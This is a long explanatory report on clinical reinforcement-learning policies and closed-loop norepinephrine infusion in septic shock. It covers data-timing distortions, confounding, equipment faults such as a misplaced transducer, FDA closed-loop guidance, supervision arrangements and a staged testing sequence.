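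Frost and colleagues used records of intensive care patients on insulin infusions to measure how often dividing a record into time blocks reverses the apparent order of cause and effect. They identified cases in which staff took a glucose reading and then changed the insulin rate. When both events fell within one block, the apparent order was reversed in more than 70% of cases, and reversals became more common as the blocks grew longer. Averaging within blocks also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose and merged separate insulin decisions into one.

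### What block averages did to simulated patients

To test whether these distortions matter, Frost and colleagues ran a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the US FDA accepts as a substitute for animal studies of automatic insulin systems. They trained a policy to adjust insulin at irregular intervals, as a competent clinician would, and recorded its decisions. Three algorithms then learned from those records, either with the original timing or after conversion to regular steps of ten minutes, two hours or four hours. Each resulting policy then treated the virtual patients.

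| Training data | How the policies performed |
|---|---|
| Original timing | Two of the three algorithms clearly beat the simulated clinician |
| Ten-minute steps | One algorithm did modestly better than the clinician |
| Two-hour blocks | None beat the clinician |
| Four-hour blocks | All did worse than the clinician |

The algorithm that never outperformed the clinician was designed only to imitate clinicians. Policies trained on data grouped into four-hour blocks performed up to 60% worse than those trained on data with its original timing.

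This did not show in the retrospective scores. For policies trained on two- or four-hour blocks, fitted Q-evaluation predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, though its predictions were reasonably accurate on the original data. A research team that evaluated only on its own block averages could therefore have seen encouraging scores and taken a policy that was worse than current care into a clinical trial.

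Of the 50 healthcare studies in the review, 43 had converted their data to regular time steps. Sepsis research typically uses four-hour blocks, so the warning applies directly to it. The size of the effect may differ, because blood glucose is simpler to model than septic shock, the simulated clinician acted at random times rather than in response to the patient's condition, and the experiment did not cover policies that, like the AI Clinician, start from an explicit model of how patients move between states. One reason to expect a worse effect in sepsis is that a four-hour block can mix the responses to several changes in norepinephrine dose.

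Shorter steps are only a partial remedy. The ten-minute data preserved the order of events, and the retrospective scores were fairly accurate. But policies trained on these data relied on being able to correct the dose every ten minutes, and a dose that is safe for ten minutes may be harmful if nobody adjusts it for two hours. Sun and Tang found that one- and two-hour policies did slightly better than longer ones, but they scored all their policies on records divided into regular steps, so the finding may not hold for patients treated at irregular times. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the actual times of decisions and using algorithms that account for the varying intervals.

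### Moving to another hospital or an earlier hour

Even a policy that suits the hospital where it was trained may not suit another, a problem researchers call transportability. The AI Clinician's developers addressed this by testing the policy on records from 128 other intensive care units.

Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions in the data from those hospitals, and many hospitals did not record the actual rate of the infusion pumps. The researchers excluded hospitals with doubtful data, which was sensible for the analysis but meant that the test covered only hospitals with good records. The excluded hospitals could still buy the software, and a missing infusion rate there might lead an algorithm to place a patient in the wrong state and recommend a dose suited to a different patient.

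Testing a policy on records from new hospitals also does not remove confounding. Doctors in all of them give more vasopressor to patients who look sicker, so if severity was confused with the effect of the drug when the policy was trained, the same pattern will appear in the new records. Success across 128 units shows that the pattern is widespread, but this may be because the units share the same bias.

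Moving a policy from intensive care to the emergency department is harder. Emergency patients are at the start of treatment, often before staff have placed an arterial line or repeated the lactate, whereas an intensive care database usually begins after the first litres of fluid. A patient who arrived 40 minutes ago has few of the measurements that the AI Clinician uses, and her blood pressure may be low because nobody has given her fluid yet. In intensive care, the same pressure more often means that fluid has failed to raise it. A policy trained on intensive care patients could therefore recommend a vasopressor for a patient who has not yet received fluid, and its score on intensive care records would not reflect this mistake.

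Practice also changes over time, which Nguyen and colleagues list as one reason sepsis software loses accuracy. If doctors start vasopressors earlier than they did a decade ago, a patient on a low dose today is less sick than a patient on the same dose in the training data. Using the policy would itself change practice, because patients whose doctors follow its advice would reach states through sequences of treatment that the old records do not contain.

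Some of the instability comes from the algorithm. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, learned a treatment policy, and repeated the process four more times on the same data, each from a different random starting point. The new policies agreed with the original on 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. Two hospitals could install software built in the same way from the same records and get different recommended doses for the same patient.

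### What researchers can still learn from records

Old records are still useful. Gottesman and colleagues call them a gold mine and argue that ignoring them would be unethical, since a doctor who refused to learn from colleagues' patients would be a worse doctor. They recommend using algorithms to help identify which of the treatments that doctors already use seem to work best, and to suggest small changes worth testing, because an algorithm cannot discover an excellent treatment that nobody has tried. A policy close to ordinary practice can also be evaluated on more patients, because more of them were treated as it would recommend.

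Past records are better for ruling policies out. Without exposing any patient to a policy, researchers can check whether it leaves the sickest patients untreated, lowers the vasopressor as lactate rises, or gives different advice when the clustering is rerun. Failing any of these checks is a good reason to stop, but passing them all is not enough to justify connecting the policy to a pump.

The AI Clinician has a mixed record as a source of hypotheses. Komorowski and colleagues supported its tendency to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor by citing a 2019 randomised trial in which earlier norepinephrine brought shock under control more often. But the larger CLOVERS and ARISE FLUIDS trials tested a similar strategy and found no clear benefit. Those trials gave everyone in a group roughly the same strategy, so they do not rule out that software could identify the patients who would benefit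 from it.

Researchers can correct several of the known errors with existing data, but some objections would remain after the best possible analysis.

| Objection | What better use of records can do | What still needs new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements date from after the dose | Restore the true order from exact times | Little, if staff recorded the times accurately |
| Block averages hide events | Keep the original timing | Whether staff follow the policy at those times |
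| Few patients match the policy | Pool more records and stay near usual practice | Any policy that departs far from usual practice |
| Doctors acted on unrecorded signs | Estimate how strong a hidden factor would have to be | The true effect of the dose |
| The policy moves to a new setting | Test it on local records | What happens once its advice changes care |

Confounding is the most serious obstacle for automatic dosing, because the remaining error can make a policy look better or worse than it is, and nobody can tell the size of that error from the data. A calculation like the one for the OVISS rule helps doctors judge how much to trust a finding, but it does not remove the bias. Nguyen and colleagues regard most outputs of these algorithms as hypotheses to test, and note that the usual assumption that the data include every important factor is rarely true.

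Researchers could run a policy silently on live patients to check whether it receives the right measurements in time and how often it disagrees with the doctors. They could not learn the effects of its doses this way, because the patients would still receive the doctors' doses. To measure those effects, they have to assign treatment without regard to how sick each patient looks. If a coin toss had decided the dose for the 2,000 invented patients, about 22.5% of those on the higher dose and about 30% of those on the lower dose would have died, and researchers could have measured this difference without a record of whose skin was mottled.

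## Faults, limits and human supervision of an automatic infusion

A feedback controller that keeps blood pressure at a target set by a doctor does not learn from past patient records, so it avoids confounding. But it depends on an accurate pressure reading, a pump that delivers the dose it displays, and a person who can take over, and any of these can fail while the screen looks normal.

### A transducer 20 cm below the heart

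A fluid-filled tube connects the artery to a pressure sensor, called a transducer. Staff must keep the transducer level with the heart, because the weight of the fluid in the tube affects the reading. The reading is too high if the transducer is below the heart and too low if it is above, by 7.5 mmHg for every 10 cm of height difference (Zamith, Walker and colleagues, 2025, *Should I Target the Blood Pressure from the Arterial Line*).

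Staff often clip the transducer to the infusion pole, so it doesn't move with the bed. Suppose a closed loop is holding the woman with pneumonia at her target MAP of 65 mmHg on 15 µg/min of norepinephrine. A nurse raises her bed by 20 cm but forgets to raise the transducer, and the monitor now shows 80 mmHg. The table shows the response of the illustrative proportional-integral controller from the earlier example, in a patient whose pressure rises by 1 mmHg for each extra 0.01 µg/kg/min.

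| Time after the slip | MAP on the screen | True MAP | Norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 80 mmHg | 65 mmHg | 9.8 µg/min |
| 5 minutes | 70 mmHg | 55 mmHg | 9.3 µg/min |
| 15 minutes | 68 mmHg | 53 mmHg | 6.2 µg/min |
| Once settled | 65 mmHg | 50 mmHg | 4.5 µg/min |

At 15 minutes the true pressure is 53 mmHg, but the controller is still reducing the vasopressor dose. A low-pressure alarm set at 60 mmHg never sounds, because the measured pressure stays above that limit. A doctor passing the bed sees a steady reading and a falling dose, which looks like recovery.

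The same false reading would mislead a nurse titrating by hand, but she would probably cut the dose more slowly and might wonder why the pressure jumped by 15 mmHg just as the bed moved. If the transducer slipped upwards instead, the loop would raise the true pressure to about 80 mmHg, close to the target at which more patients died in OPTPRESS.

Ordinary monitors have no alarm for a transducer at the wrong height, and staff judge the height by eye, according to *A Low-power wearable acoustic device for accurate invasive arterial pressure monitoring*. In *INPRESS*, Coolens, Dubb and colleagues (2026) surveyed 303 German clinicians, mostly intensive care nurses. About 77% knew which way a misplaced transducer shifts the reading. But when given a true MAP of 60 mmHg and two transducer positions, only 53% correctly calculated the displayed pressure for one position and 15% for the other. These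 figures are somewhat pessimistic because the researchers counted skipped questions as wrong.

An arm cuff provides an independent check on the arterial line. Zamith and colleagues suggest investigating when the two differ by more than 10 mmHg, and here they should differ by 15. But cuffs are least reliable when pressure is low. In one study they cite, cuffs read 13 mmHg too high on average in patients with low blood pressure and missed 64% of the readings below 60 mmHg. The woman's cuff might therefore show 63 mmHg, which would seem to confirm the arterial line's false reading of 65.

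The check would also raise many alarms when the transducer is in the right place. Zamith and colleagues describe another study in which 21% of septic patients on vasopressors had a gap of at least 10 mmHg that would have changed their treatment.

A limit on how fast the dose can fall gives staff more time. If the controller could cut norepinephrine by no more than 20% in any 15 minutes, the woman's true pressure would be about 61 mmHg after 15 minutes instead of 53. The limit would also slow a correct reduction, but that does less harm than a sudden drop in pressure.

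### Damped, flushed and disconnected lines

Other sensor faults are easier for software to detect because they change the shape of the pressure wave. An air bubble, clot or kink can damp the signal, which lowers the peaks and raises the troughs. The mean changes much less, so damping affects a loop that controls MAP less than one that controls systolic pressure.

When a nurse flushes the arterial line, the monitor briefly shows a very high pressure, and a naive controller would cut the norepinephrine dose. If the line disconnects, the reading collapses and the same controller would raise the dose to its maximum. Taking the median of several minutes of readings, as the Avicenne trial did, filters out the flush but not a disconnection. To catch a disconnection, the software can check the pressure signal for a pulse. If there is none, either the line has disconnected or the patient is in cardiac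 arrest, and both need a person at the bedside immediately.

An arterial line that is working correctly can also give a misleading reading. In patients on high-dose norepinephrine, the pressure measured at the wrist is often 5–6 mmHg lower than the pressure near the heart, and occasionally more than 15 mmHg lower. A closed loop that relies on the wrist reading would give more drug than the target requires. Zamith and colleagues note that moving the line to the groin often shows that the pressure is adequate and lets doctors reduce the dose.

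### Empty syringes and drug left in the tubing

Norepinephrine usually comes in a syringe of about 50 ml, which staff may replace several times a day. *Automatic versus manual changeovers of norepinephrine infusion pumps in critically ill adults* (Greau, Lascarrou and colleagues, 2015) compared syringe changes made by nurses by hand with those made automatically by a linked pair of pumps in 50 patients. MAP fell by at least 20% after 12.4% of the manual changes and 5.5% of the automatic ones. Drops below 50 mmHg were about equally common in both groups. The researchers assigned the last patients to automatic changes without randomising them, which weakens the comparison.

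The pumps in that study sounded a warning when 2 ml remained. With the unit's standard dilution, 2 ml would last the woman almost an hour at 15 µg/min, but a patient on 1 µg/kg/min would have 12 minutes. A loop that raises the dose shortens the warning time, so the alarm should depend on the minutes left rather than the volume.

Changing to a syringe of a different strength is riskier than changing to one of the same strength. In *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps*, MAP moved by more than 25% after 15% of 764 automatic changeovers. The concentration changed in 15% of the changeovers, but these accounted for half of the incidents. When a nurse switches to a weaker solution, the pump speeds up to keep the dose constant, but the tubing still holds the stronger solution, so the patient briefly gets too much and blood pressure rises.

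A closed loop could make this worse by cutting the rate in response to the rise, just before the weaker solution arrived, so that the patient then got too little drug. The pump therefore needs to signal each syringe change to the controller, so that the controller can hold the rate steady or allow for the drug still in the line.

Tubing also causes errors at other times. When several drugs share one catheter channel, the mixture inside it depends on earlier pump rates, as *Analytical method for calculation of deviations from intended dosages during multi-infusion* describes. If a nurse speeds up a sedative in that channel, the norepinephrine already there reaches the blood faster, although its own pump rate has not changed. The height of the connecting tap can also cause a small extra dose or delay the drug when a new syringe starts, according to *Effect of vertical stopcock position on start-up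 fluid delivery in syringe pumps*. Giving norepinephrine its own channel prevents the mixing but does not remove the effect of tap height.

### A bleed that looks like worsening sepsis

The loop can treat the wrong illness even when every component works correctly. Suppose two nights later the woman starts to bleed from a stomach ulcer. Her pressure begins to fall, and over 40 minutes the controller raises norepinephrine from 6 to 14 µg/min, so the screen still shows 65 mmHg.

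A spreading infection would produce the same two curves. A doctor would distinguish bleeding from infection by a falling blood count or black stools, which a pressure controller doesn't measure. The woman needs blood and someone to stop the bleeding, while more norepinephrine narrows vessels that are already short of blood.

As with a failing heart, the steady blood pressure hides the bleed. The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices also describes this hazard. A dose alarm set for any rise of 50% within an hour would catch this bleed when the infusion reached 9 µg/min. It would also have sounded at 2:12 on the woman's first afternoon, when her nurse raised the dose from 9 to 11 µg/min, more than half an hour before calling the doctor. But it would sound for almost every patient in the first hours of shock, when doses normally climb.

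### What the FDA asks manufacturers to build and test

The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that did not follow it would have to justify another approach. It recommends protection against faults in the patient's response, the equipment and the way people use it. A component that works well enough alone may be inadequate in a loop. For example, a monitor that is sometimes wrong by 10 mmHg is tolerable when a nurse interprets its readings, but may be unacceptable when those readings control a pump.

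The main safeguards would apply to a norepinephrine loop as follows:

- **Dose limits.** The device should have upper and lower limits, a limit on how fast the rate changes, and a limit on the total over time, including drug that has not yet taken effect.
- **Fault detection.** The software should recognise a poor signal, a failing pump or a lost connection.
- **Fallback.** The device should enter a safe state after a fault without getting in the way of staff who take over.
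- **Alarms and display.** Staff should be able to see the current and past doses, which mode is running and why it changed. An alarm should sound if the pump stays at its maximum without reaching the target.
- **A log.** The device should record every change of mode and every intervention, so that investigators can reconstruct what went wrong.

The hardest part for a vasopressor is choosing what the device should do after a fault. Stopping the pump is dangerous, because only about a quarter of the drug's effect would remain after six minutes. In the FDA's example of a disconnected sensor, the device keeps delivering the drug at a fixed rate and alerts staff. But the fault may already have changed the latest rate. If staff found the woman's misplaced transducer after 15 minutes, holding the latest rate would leave her on 6.2 µg/min. The device should return to 15 µg/min, the rate before the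 pressure jumped, so it needs to store past rates. Automatic fluid should stop after a fault, because a short pause is usually safer than an unwatched infusion.

The FDA recommends simulating varied patient responses and faults that occur at bad moments, then repeating some of these tests with the real pump and monitor connected to a simulated patient. Manufacturers should also show that typical users can respond to each fault in time. If the instructions rely on a nurse noticing danger, the manufacturer has to show that nurses do notice it. The agency adds that some mistakes appear only in real use, so simulated wards may not be enough.

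Training should cover when the device is close to its limits and how to switch it off. The FDA suggests letting trainees experience automation failures and missed alarms during practice. Its guidance makes no specific recommendations on clinical study design or machine learning, for which the agency asks companies to consult it.

### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

Dose limits can also constrain a learned policy. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) worked with experts to define four hazards that the AI Clinician should avoid, then looked for these hazards at 984,269 decision points in intensive care records.

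| Hazard | Patient's condition | Treatment | How often doctors gave it in that condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | MAP below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 54% |
| Too much vasopressor | MAP above 95 mmHg | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2.5% |
| Untreated low volume | MAP of 55 mmHg or less, central venous pressure of 5 mmHg or less | No fluid | 54% |
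| Too much fluid | MAP of 75 mmHg or more, central venous pressure of 15 mmHg or more, over 10 litres accumulated | More than 240 ml an hour | 37% |

Doctors made 21,489 of these hazardous decisions, or 2.2% of the total. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079. It did better than the doctors on three of the hazards, but the difference on untreated low volume could be due to chance. The researchers then retrained it with a 30-point penalty, set by trial and error, for each hazardous decision. The retrained version would have made 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors.

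This is a modest improvement, since the retrained policy still chose a hazardous treatment at about one decision point in 52, even on the data it had learned from. The algorithm can still choose a penalized dose if the estimated benefit is larger than the penalty. A fixed limit in the pump would block every overdose in the table, but it could not correct the two kinds of undertreatment, for which the software would have to call a doctor.

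Fixed limits also need an override, since some of the doctors' hazardous decisions were probably deliberate. Festor and colleagues mention that doctors left low blood pressure untreated in patients near the end of life, and that patients with bleeding around the brain may need high blood pressure. They also suspect that doctors left some very sick patients on high vasopressor doses by mistake after their blood pressure had recovered. They did not measure whether the hazardous decisions harmed anyone.

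### Who watches the pump

A hospital could supervise a loop in several ways. The response times below are estimates based on how fast norepinephrine acts, and nobody has tested them in septic shock.

| Arrangement | Who watches | What triggers a call | Time to respond | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff confirm each change | Bedside nurse | Every proposed change | About 5 minutes | The rate stays the same |
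| Automatic changes within a dose range and rate limit | Bedside nurse | A limit, a doubtful reading or a pump fault | 2 to 5 minutes | The pump stays at the limit or its fallback rate, and a second nurse gets the alarm |
| Automatic vasopressor, with fluid by order | Bedside nurse and a doctor | The same, plus a fast-rising dose | 5 minutes for the nurse, 15 for the doctor | Vasopressor continues up to its limit, with no extra fluid |
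| Remote supervision of several patients | Remote clinician and local staff | The same, on a central screen | 5 minutes for local staff to reach the bed | The pump does the same, and the hospital's emergency team gets the alarm |

Requiring a nurse to confirm each change is the easiest arrangement to defend, but it offers little when the nurse is busy. If a patient's pressure drops to 45 mmHg while the nurse is with someone else, the infusion stays at the same rate until the nurse can approve a change. A nurse who has approved 30 sensible changes may also approve the next without checking the transducer.

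The nurse could let the system change the dose automatically between 5 and 20 µg/min, with no reduction faster than 20% in 15 minutes. In the worked case, the lower limit would hold the dose at 5 µg/min instead of letting it fall to 4.5, which hardly helps. A lower limit protects a patient only if it is close to the dose she needs, so someone would have to reset it as that dose changes. In the Avicenne trial, small changes were automatic but repeated large increases or decreases needed approval, a reasonable compromise that deserves another test.

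If the range also covers automatic fluid, the patient could receive litres she does not need while an alarm goes unanswered. Requiring a doctor to order fluid avoids this and takes little time. The rising-dose alarm then has the clear purpose of bringing a doctor who can look for bleeding, test the response to fluid and examine the heart. Of the four arrangements, this one best matches the evidence, most of which concerns norepinephrine alone.

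Remote supervision is the hardest kind to justify. A remote clinician cannot level a transducer, reconnect a line or feel cold skin, so every equipment fault needs a person nearby. If each loop alerts the supervisor twice an hour and each alert takes five minutes to handle, six patients take up the whole hour. If two patients have emergencies at once, one has to wait. A remote expert could still help a small hospital by reviewing targets and rising doses while local nurses handle the pumps.

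### Whether supervisors notice in time

The FDA warns that people who watch automation may check it less often, lose track of the patient's condition and forget how to do the task themselves, but it gives no figures. The closest evidence on sepsis is the simulation in which doctors let through about one unsafe dose in six, even with a researcher prompting them.

Alarms are meant to prompt staff to check the system, but when faults are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose a transducer slips once in 200 hours of automatic control, and a cross-check catches every slip but also raises a false alarm once in ten hours. Staff would then answer 21 alarms to find one real fault. Nurses who learn that an alarm is nearly always false tend to answer it more slowly, which is known as alarm fatigue. Designers could reserve the loudest alarm for a combination of signs, such as a sudden jump in pressure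 and a mismatch with the cuff reading, but that alarm would miss some real slips.

No hospital has used automatic vasopressors routinely for long enough to measure whether nurses lose the skill of titrating by hand. The German survey gives some reason to worry that they might. Clinicians who handle arterial lines as part of their work already struggled with the transducer calculation, and the more experienced ones did better. If practice explains part of that advantage, nurses who titrate less will find it harder to take over when the loop fails, and the patients they take over will be the most difficult ones. Hospitals could have nurses run the pump manually for part of each week, though this would use some of the time that automation saves.

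### How insulin pumps gained authority

Automated insulin delivery shows how a closed-loop system can be given more control in stages. Early devices could only pause insulin when glucose was low. Later ones paused it before a predicted low, and current hybrid systems adjust insulin continuously but rely on the user to announce meals. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes an October 2026 framework for the next stage, systems that work without meal announcements. To qualify for the lowest class, a system must keep glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL for more than half the time, and glucose must be below 54 mg/dL for less than 1% of the time. Trials must also enrol representative patients and measure distress and quality of life.

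One new algorithm, MiniMed Vivera, is close to that stage. In a trial reported by Bellini (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*, 24 adults with type 1 diabetes had glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 82.3% of the time when they announced every meal and 73.8% when they announced none. Dangerously low glucose was rare in both phases. The participants' diabetes was already well controlled, so time in this range may fall further for other people who don't announce meals.

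Insulin loops also have much stronger evidence than vasopressor loops. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 people and found that automation increased time in the normal range by 22 percentage points. In October 2026 the FDA cleared another system, twiist, for type 2 diabetes after a 13-week trial in which time in range rose from 57% to 73%. That trial had no control group (Sequel Med Tech, *Sequel Presents Pivotal Trial of the twiist™ Automated Insulin Delivery System*, 2026), so closer attention during the study may explain part of the gain.

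Trials in sicker people are smaller. Among 49 surgical patients in *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery*, glucose was in range 76.4% of the time with a hybrid loop and 61.2% with an ordinary pump. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a fully automatic system in 26 people on dialysis, whose glucose was in range 52.8% of the time, compared with 37.7% on their usual treatment. The only severe episode of low glucose during the automatic period happened while the algorithm was not running. Designers of a vasopressor loop should therefore count harm during interruptions and handovers as well as harm under automatic control.

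### What the ventilator trial found

Closed-loop ventilation is a closer precedent because the patients are critically ill. The software uses continuous measurements to adjust oxygen, pressure and breathing rate. Clinicians choose the target ranges and can override them. If a patient deteriorates while the machine is reducing support, the machine automatically restores the previous level.

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (Sinnige, Buiteman-Kruizinga and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in 1,201 patients at seven intensive care units. Patients on closed-loop ventilation had a median of 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator in the first 28, compared with 16.3 for those on protocolized conventional ventilation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By day 28, 37.2% of the closed-loop group and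 36.5% of the conventional group had died, according to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*. Severe lack of oxygen was less common with closed-loop ventilation (16.0% against 21.1%), but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

The loop also kept more patients within the desired ventilation settings, though only 13% of patients had enough data for that comparison. Better control of the measurements did not clearly help patients, at least compared with skilled staff using a protocol, and automatic vasopressors could easily produce the same result. But the trial shows that intensive care units can run a loop for days, with the ventilator in its assigned mode for a median of 96% of patient hours, without a large increase in deaths. A vasopressor loop that matched good manual care and saved nurses time would still be worth having,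 though the ventilator trial did not establish that its loop saved time.

### Where the comparison with septic shock fails

Most people who use a closed-loop insulin system are awake and have lived with diabetes for years. They can feel their blood sugar dropping and eat sugar, and they know how their bodies respond to insulin. A sedated patient in septic shock cannot report that anything is wrong, and her response to norepinephrine may change from hour to hour.

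The ventilator measures oxygen, carbon dioxide and the patient's own breathing, so one reading can reveal a fault in another. A loop that reads only MAP has no other measurement to check it against. It also lacks the ventilator's simple fallback of returning to the previous level of support, because the previous dose may be wrong if the patient has since started to bleed.

Withholding the drug is also safer with insulin than with norepinephrine. Early insulin devices could only withhold insulin, and a false low reading usually led to a few hours of high glucose, which the user could correct. In the case of the slipped transducer, all of the harm came from lowering the norepinephrine dose. The obvious equivalent of those devices for patients recovering from septic shock, a loop that can lower norepinephrine but not raise it, would therefore still need a limit on how fast the dose can fall,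 a second measurement of pressure and a nurse close enough to check the transducer.

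## The tests a supervised loop would have to pass

A slipped transducer or a hidden bleed can make a well-designed loop dangerous, so developers need to know how the loop handles such problems before it controls a pump for a patient in septic shock. They can find out in stages, starting with tests that put no patient at risk.

### The order of the tests

In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) describes six steps of evidence for a learned policy. Developers define the decision in terms that clinicians accept, check whether past records can support a comparison, estimate the policy's value, search for conditions in which it fails, test it prospectively, and monitor it after release. Zhao argues that the evidence should be stronger when an action takes effect quickly or is hard to reverse. By that standard, giving norepinephrine automatically requires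 stronger evidence than advising clinicians, and giving fluid automatically requires the strongest evidence of the three.

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* describes a similar path for software that helps doctors choose heart-rhythm drugs. Tests at other hospitals are followed by silent evaluation, and clinicians see the software's output only after that.

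A loop also controls a pump, so the sequence below adds bench tests, animal experiments and a stage in which a nurse confirms each change. Neither framework specifies which results should stop the testing of a vasopressor loop, so those in the table are inferences from how the drug and equipment behave.

| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
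| Audit of data and timing | Whether records give the true order of events | What a different dose would have done | Readings and doses that nobody can put in order |
| Simulation and bench faults | Whether the software handles known faults | Faults that nobody thought to include | A dangerous fault without an alarm |
| Infected animals, one to two days | Whether control lasts as the illness changes | How older, sicker people respond | Growing swings, or more organ damage than with manual dosing |
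| Silent evaluation | Whether live data arrive complete and on time | The effect of the software's doses | Missed faults or frequent false alarms |
| Advice | How staff use the suggested doses | Control at the software's own pace | Staff following unsafe doses |
| Confirmed changes | Whether commands reach the right pump | Safety without the confirmation | Any command to the wrong pump |
| Bounded automatic control | Whether loop and staff cope together for days | Rare harm, or better survival | Repeated serious harm caused by the loop |
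| Randomised trial | Whether patients fare better, or no worse | Very rare harm | More deaths or organ injury |
| Monitoring after release | Rare harm and changes over time | What would have happened without the loop | The same serious fault at several hospitals |

### Records, faults and infected animals

The audit matters because staff often react within minutes. In the intensive care records that Frost and colleagues studied, staff typically raised insulin 14 minutes after a high glucose reading and reduced it eight minutes after a low one, so a four-hour block usually contains both the reading and the reaction. Norepinephrine acts so quickly that if the pump's clock is three minutes ahead, blood pressure can appear to rise before the dose does. No source gives a limit for this error, but 30 seconds would be reasonable.

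A simple pressure controller needs the audit mainly to measure delays and drug sensitivity, but a learned policy needs a much more extensive audit. Zhao recommends that researchers use at least two kinds of off-policy evaluation and report the effective sample size and any disagreement between the results. Zhao also warns against expressing an absolute safety rule only as a large penalty, which was the weakness of the retrained AI Clinician. Absolute dose limits belong in the pump software, where the policy cannot change them.

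Developers can then create faults deliberately. Six faults, five levels of drug sensitivity, three delays and three starting pressures make 270 combinations. A computer can simulate each combination thousands of times with different signal noise, and engineers can repeat the worst cases on a bench with the real pump and monitor. A possible stopping criterion, again an inference, is a true MAP that stays below 55 mmHg for five minutes without an alarm.

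The longer animal tests that Sasaki and colleagues want would need live bacteria, antibiotics and some animals with weakened hearts to be informative about sepsis. Staff following the same dosing rules by hand would treat a comparison group. During the experiment, the researchers could change syringes, lighten the sedation and cause a small bleed in some animals to see whether the dose alarm sounds before blood pressure falls. The experiment could expose common failures but could not establish that a loop is safe, because even if 12 animals came through without a dangerous failure, a true failure rate of up to 22% would remain plausible.

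### Running silently beside a patient

Silent evaluation tests software on live patients, in its intended setting, without affecting their care. According to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, this stage has received less attention than algorithm development or clinical trials. The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes an international project, CANAIRI, that is drafting guidance for it.

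The framework for heart-rhythm drugs lists what researchers should measure at this stage, including missing data, delays, performance in different groups of patients, and how often patients differ from those the software was built for. For a pressure loop, they should also count undetected sensor faults and false alarms. If a transducer slips once in 200 hours, the invented rate from the earlier example, observing ten slips would take about 2,000 hours, or 50 patients for 40 hours each. A research nurse would have to check the transducer's height throughout to identify the slips the software missed.

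Feedback controllers create another difficulty, because the patient receives the nurse's dose while the controller reacts as if its own dose had been given and had failed. Suppose the MAP is 60 mmHg, the target is 65, and the nurse keeps norepinephrine at 9 µg/min. The illustrative proportional-integral controller would first propose about 11 µg/min. If the pressure stayed at 60, its integral term would keep growing, and the proposed dose would reach about 32 µg/min after an hour. It might never have risen that high if the pump had delivered the 11 µg/min first proposed.

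Researchers can avoid this by restarting the controller from the nurse's actual rate before each comparison and judging only its next step. They would catch unsafe individual proposals but could not tell whether the loop would oscillate.

### Two studies of the AI Clinician with no public results

The AI Clinician's developers planned to take it from silent evaluation to the bedside in two Imperial College London studies, XP1 and XP2. They registered XP1 as *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* and XP2 as *AI Clinician XP2*. Both involve NHS hospital trusts in England.

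| | XP1 (NCT05287477) | XP2 (NCT05748301) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Compares the software's doses with actual ones, then shows its advice to clinicians | Runs in real time on computers at the bedside |
| Setting | Two NHS trusts | Four intensive care units in two NHS trusts |
| Planned size | 15 patients | 64 participants, counting patients and doctors |
| Randomised | No | No |
| Status in 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

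Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022, according to its research summary. The XP2 registration describes XP1 in the past tense, as a study in which off-duty doctors looked at batches of patient data, so at least part of it probably took place. XP2 was due to finish in June 2023, but Imperial last updated its entry that February. As of December 2026, neither study appears to have public results.

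XP1 would be too small to find rare dangerous advice. If all 15 patients stayed for the full 72 hours that the AI Clinician covers, the software would make 270 pairs of recommendations. If one pair in 1,000 were dangerous, the chance of seeing none would be about 76%. XP2 aimed to test whether the software could run in working units, in preparation for a large randomised trial.

The XP1 registration estimates that the AI Clinician could reduce deaths by 10% in relative terms. The original off-policy scores implied a much larger fall in mortality, from about 22% to 8%. The smaller estimate is more believable but harder to confirm, because it would mean only three fewer deaths per 100 patients if 30% die under current care.

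Learned policies have been tested in patients in other fields. The three human trials in the review by Frost and colleagues covered glucose control in type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and incontinence after prostate surgery. No prospective trial appears to have reported results from using a reinforcement-learning policy to guide fluid or vasopressor doses in sepsis.

*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* is a protocol for testing whether clinicians can tell AI-generated treatment plans from human ones. Such a test can expose absurd advice without putting patients at risk, but a plan that clinicians mistake for a doctor's may still be wrong.

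The second is VASSPR, a trial of when to start vasopressin (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*). Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched each month between starting it when the dose of norepinephrine or its equivalent reached 0.1 µg/kg/min and when it reached 0.4. Enrolment has closed, and BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants. The trial uses fixed thresholds instead of the learned OVISS rule, but if the lower threshold does not help, there will be less reason to expect much from a rule that starts vasopressin early in almost everyone.

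### From advice to confirmed pump changes

Once silent evaluation has gone well, researchers can show the suggested rate to the nurse, who still sets the pump. The researchers then learn how often staff accept the advice, how long they take to respond, and why they refuse it. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI decision support, covers this stage. The test applies to the software and the staff together, because a nurse can delay or change the suggested rate.

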